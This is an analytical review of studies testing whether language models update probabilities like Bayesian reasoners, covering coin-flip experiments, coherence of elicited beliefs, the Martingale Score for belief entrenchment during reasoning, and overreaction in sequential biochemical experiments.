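Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, imagined a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have results and a language model generates the rest. They tested a simpler version with simulated coin flips. Each model was given 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 30, 50 or 70 percent of the time, and then generated 25 or 100 more. If the model is learning about a coin with a fixed bias, its probability of heads on the next flip should not drift, on average, as it generates more flips. Over 25 flips, most of the models, including GPT-3 and Llama 2, stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent over 100 flips, and Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

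Long runs are a harsh test because even a small chance of going off track at each flip adds up. If that chance is 1 percent, a model has a 22 percent chance of going off track within 25 flips and a 63 percent chance within 100.

The failures also rule out only a Bayesian who is learning about a fixed coin. A model's probability that the hundredth flip will be heads is automatically a martingale as it generates the earlier flips, because its probabilities for whole sequences are consistent with one another. Its probability that the next flip will be heads can drift, because the next flip is a different event each time. A Bayesian who thought the coin was changing would also let that probability drift.

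Later work has made the result look less damaging. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the failures but measure how much they worsen predictions. After 256 flips, the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models were worse than a Bayesian's by 0.020 and 0.011 bits per flip, on a scale where predicting a fair coin gives a loss of one bit per flip. Their predictions from few examples are stronger evidence, because almost any sensible method predicts well after 256 flips. With few examples, the models were closer to a Bayesian than to someone who uses the frequencies so far. The models gave different predictions when the same examples came in a different order, and Chlon and colleagues trace this to the part of the model that records each word's position.

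Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one text. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. *Position* (2025) describes a similar early drift in prior-fitted networks, which learn to make Bayesian predictions. Passing the test after the early answers is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a model that copied a randomly chosen earlier answer each time would also pass, even if it knew nothing about the question. Kim and colleagues also found that reducing the drift did not always improve calibration.

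### Beliefs that conflict before any evidence arrives

The martingale property follows from a sum over possible signals, and a researcher can ask a model for each term in such a sum. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) did this with seven recent models, asking each question in a separate conversation. For example, a model gave the probability that a claim was true, the probability that its source was careful, the probability of the claim if the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careless. The first figure should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probability of each kind of source. The average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, but larger for other models.

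Questioning a language model repeatedly separates noise from lasting inconsistency, which is impossible with a single record of a person's beliefs. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but when Potash reworded the questions, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, while much of Gemini's inconsistency remained. A wrong model of the evidence doesn't excuse a lasting gap, because all of a language model's answers should come from the same model of the evidence. A language model that answers hypothetical questions coherently may still update incoherently when real evidence arrives.

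*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) provides some evidence that coherence improves with capability. It reports that, among models trained only to predict text, larger and more capable ones updated their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

Irrelevant text can also change a model's probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a share's return was to fall in various ranges. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave two adjoining ranges probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 but gave the combined range 0.82 instead of 0.78. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase such inconsistencies tenfold. This complicates tests of reasoning, because reasoning adds text, and the added text alone might change a belief.

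### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, apply the test to the reasoning that models write out before they answer. They used six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Some questions asked for forecasts of real events. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. A third set asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o also acted as a judge, reading the reasoning and writing down a probability for each step. The Martingale Score is the slope from regressing each change in belief on the belief before it, which should be zero for a Bayesian with a correct model. He and colleagues call a positive slope belief entrenchment, because high beliefs then tend to rise and low ones to fall. They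 ran each model with three different instructions, which gives 18 slopes for each kind of question. These are the results when models reasoned step by step:

| Questions | Average slope per step | Positive slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 15 of 18 |
| Value-laden questions | 0.103 | 18 of 18 |

A slope of 0.037 means that at each step, the change in a belief of 0.9 is about 3 percentage points more positive than the change in a belief of 0.1. The average given for paper review matches the individual results only if the three negative slopes are counted as positive. If they are counted as negative, the average is about 0.057. All three came from prompts with instructions to argue only for the model's existing belief, which is odd if the slope measures entrenchment. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, 12 of the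 18 slopes were negative, though none differed significantly from zero.

He and colleagues also found that forecasts were less accurate in the setups whose slopes were further from zero. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25, and setups with a slope of about 0.04 did worse. This is good evidence that those forecasts were more extreme than the models' knowledge justified. It is weaker evidence that reasoning made them too extreme, because the comparison is between different setups, not between beliefs before and after reasoning. He and colleagues did not establish a link between slope and accuracy for paper review.

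Molavi has been cited for the claim that the martingale property is "the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality", but his theorem gives a much weaker condition. A positive slope is therefore evidence only against Bayesian updating from a correct model.

### Other reasons for a positive slope

A model might understate its confidence at first. Suppose its first report is 10 percent closer to 1/2 than its real assessment, and its last report matches that assessment. It then reports an assessment of 0.8 first as 0.77 and later as 0.80, and one of 0.2 first as 0.23 and later as 0.20. The assessments never change, but regressing the change in the report on the first report gives a slope of 0.03/0.27, or about 0.11.

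The published slopes are for single steps, and they compound. Over five steps, the forecasting slope of 0.037 grows to about 0.20, and the slope of 0.103 for value-laden questions grows to about 0.63. For caution alone to explain these totals, the first reports would have to be about 17 percent too close to 1/2 for forecasting and 39 percent too close for value-laden questions. The 17 percent figure is easy to believe, but the 39 percent figure is much less plausible.

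The models also received no new evidence while they reasoned, so a Bayesian with unlimited computing power would have had no reason to change her mind. A reasoner with limited computing power can learn from working through a problem, as someone learns the answer to a long multiplication by doing it on paper. But if she can predict which way the work will move her belief, she should move it now. A positive slope therefore means that her early beliefs are too cautious or her later ones too confident, but it doesn't show which.

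Comparing the accuracy of early and late beliefs would help distinguish a cautious start from growing overconfidence. He and colleagues report a small tendency for reasoning to move beliefs towards the truth, which fits a cautious start better. Growing confidence alone isn't a sign of entrenchment, since a Bayesian who is learning also becomes more confident on average. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks two models as they research forecasting questions. Both became more confident, and their forecasts generally improved. One model's average Brier score fell from 0.200 to 0.160 on a set of 229 questions.

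The judging procedure could also create a positive slope. He and colleagues asked the judge for its own probability, as an outside observer, so the score describes a reader's beliefs and not necessarily those of the model that wrote the reasoning. They also showed the judge all the steps at once, so its first probability could reflect the conclusion, whereas the martingale property requires each belief to be based only on information available at the time. If the judge gave 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for an argument that ended in a firm yes, and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for one that ended in a firm no, the slope would be 0.43. GPT-4o's readings correlated well with those of other models and two human judges, but the humans followed the same procedure, so their agreement doesn't remove this problem.

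Independent random errors by the judge, by contrast, lower the measured slope. If the judge overestimates a belief, the next change will look too low. Suppose true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. A true slope of 0.08 would then be measured as about 0.04. Such errors therefore can't explain the positive slopes and may make them look smaller than they are.

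He and colleagues made little use of the chance to rerun a model, because they ran all but one of the models on a setting that produces nearly the same text each time. A sharper test would save the reasoning halfway, let the model finish it many times in different ways, and compare the average final belief with the belief at the halfway point. The researcher would give the judge only the text up to the belief it was rating. The test would still need many questions, since all the runs on one question share the same correct answer.

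### Overreaction to experimental data

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to find the best combination of ingredients for a task such as speeding up a chemical reaction or improving a protein. In each of ten rounds, they proposed a batch of experiments and saw the results. A judge read their reasoning from each round and gave every option, such as a particular solvent, a probability of belonging to the best combination.

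Akke and colleagues calculated the slope and excess movement. Errors in judging the beliefs look like overreaction on both measures, so they corrected for these errors. For the slope, they used the previous round's belief as an instrument, because its error is unrelated to the errors in the next change. For excess movement, they estimated the noise from how strongly successive changes reversed each other, and subtracted it. They checked the method on a simulated Bayesian whose beliefs they recorded with errors. The correction changed its slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and its excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001.

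After these corrections, the real models still had negative slopes and positive excess movement in every round. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as in later rounds. The corrected figure for excess movement is probably too low, because the method also subtracts reversals that come from overreacting and then correcting the mistake.

A wrong prior could explain some of this. The belief analysis covers only six data sets, and the best combination in each stayed the same in every run. If the models began with inaccurate beliefs about these particular problems, they would have had to revise them a lot even if they updated correctly. But the result was the same when Akke and colleagues replaced the chemical names with unrelated words, such as types of car and tree, and shuffled them between runs. In that version, knowledge of chemistry could not have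 misled the models. They might still have begun with arbitrary preferences for certain words, though this should matter less in later rounds.

Exaggeration is harder to rule out, because the recorded beliefs were clearly overconfident and Akke and colleagues could not tell whether the models or the judge had overstated them. They also inferred beliefs from the experiments each model chose and found the same overreaction. This adds less support than it seems to, because a Bayesian who deliberately tries one option after another will change her choices every round while her beliefs hardly move.

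Akke and colleagues suggest that models may entrench their views when they receive no data and overreact when they do. But the studies differ in how they recorded beliefs. In the biochemical study, the judge read one round at a time and could not see later rounds. The change of sign could therefore come partly from the judging, and separating the two explanations would require recording beliefs the same way on both kinds of task.
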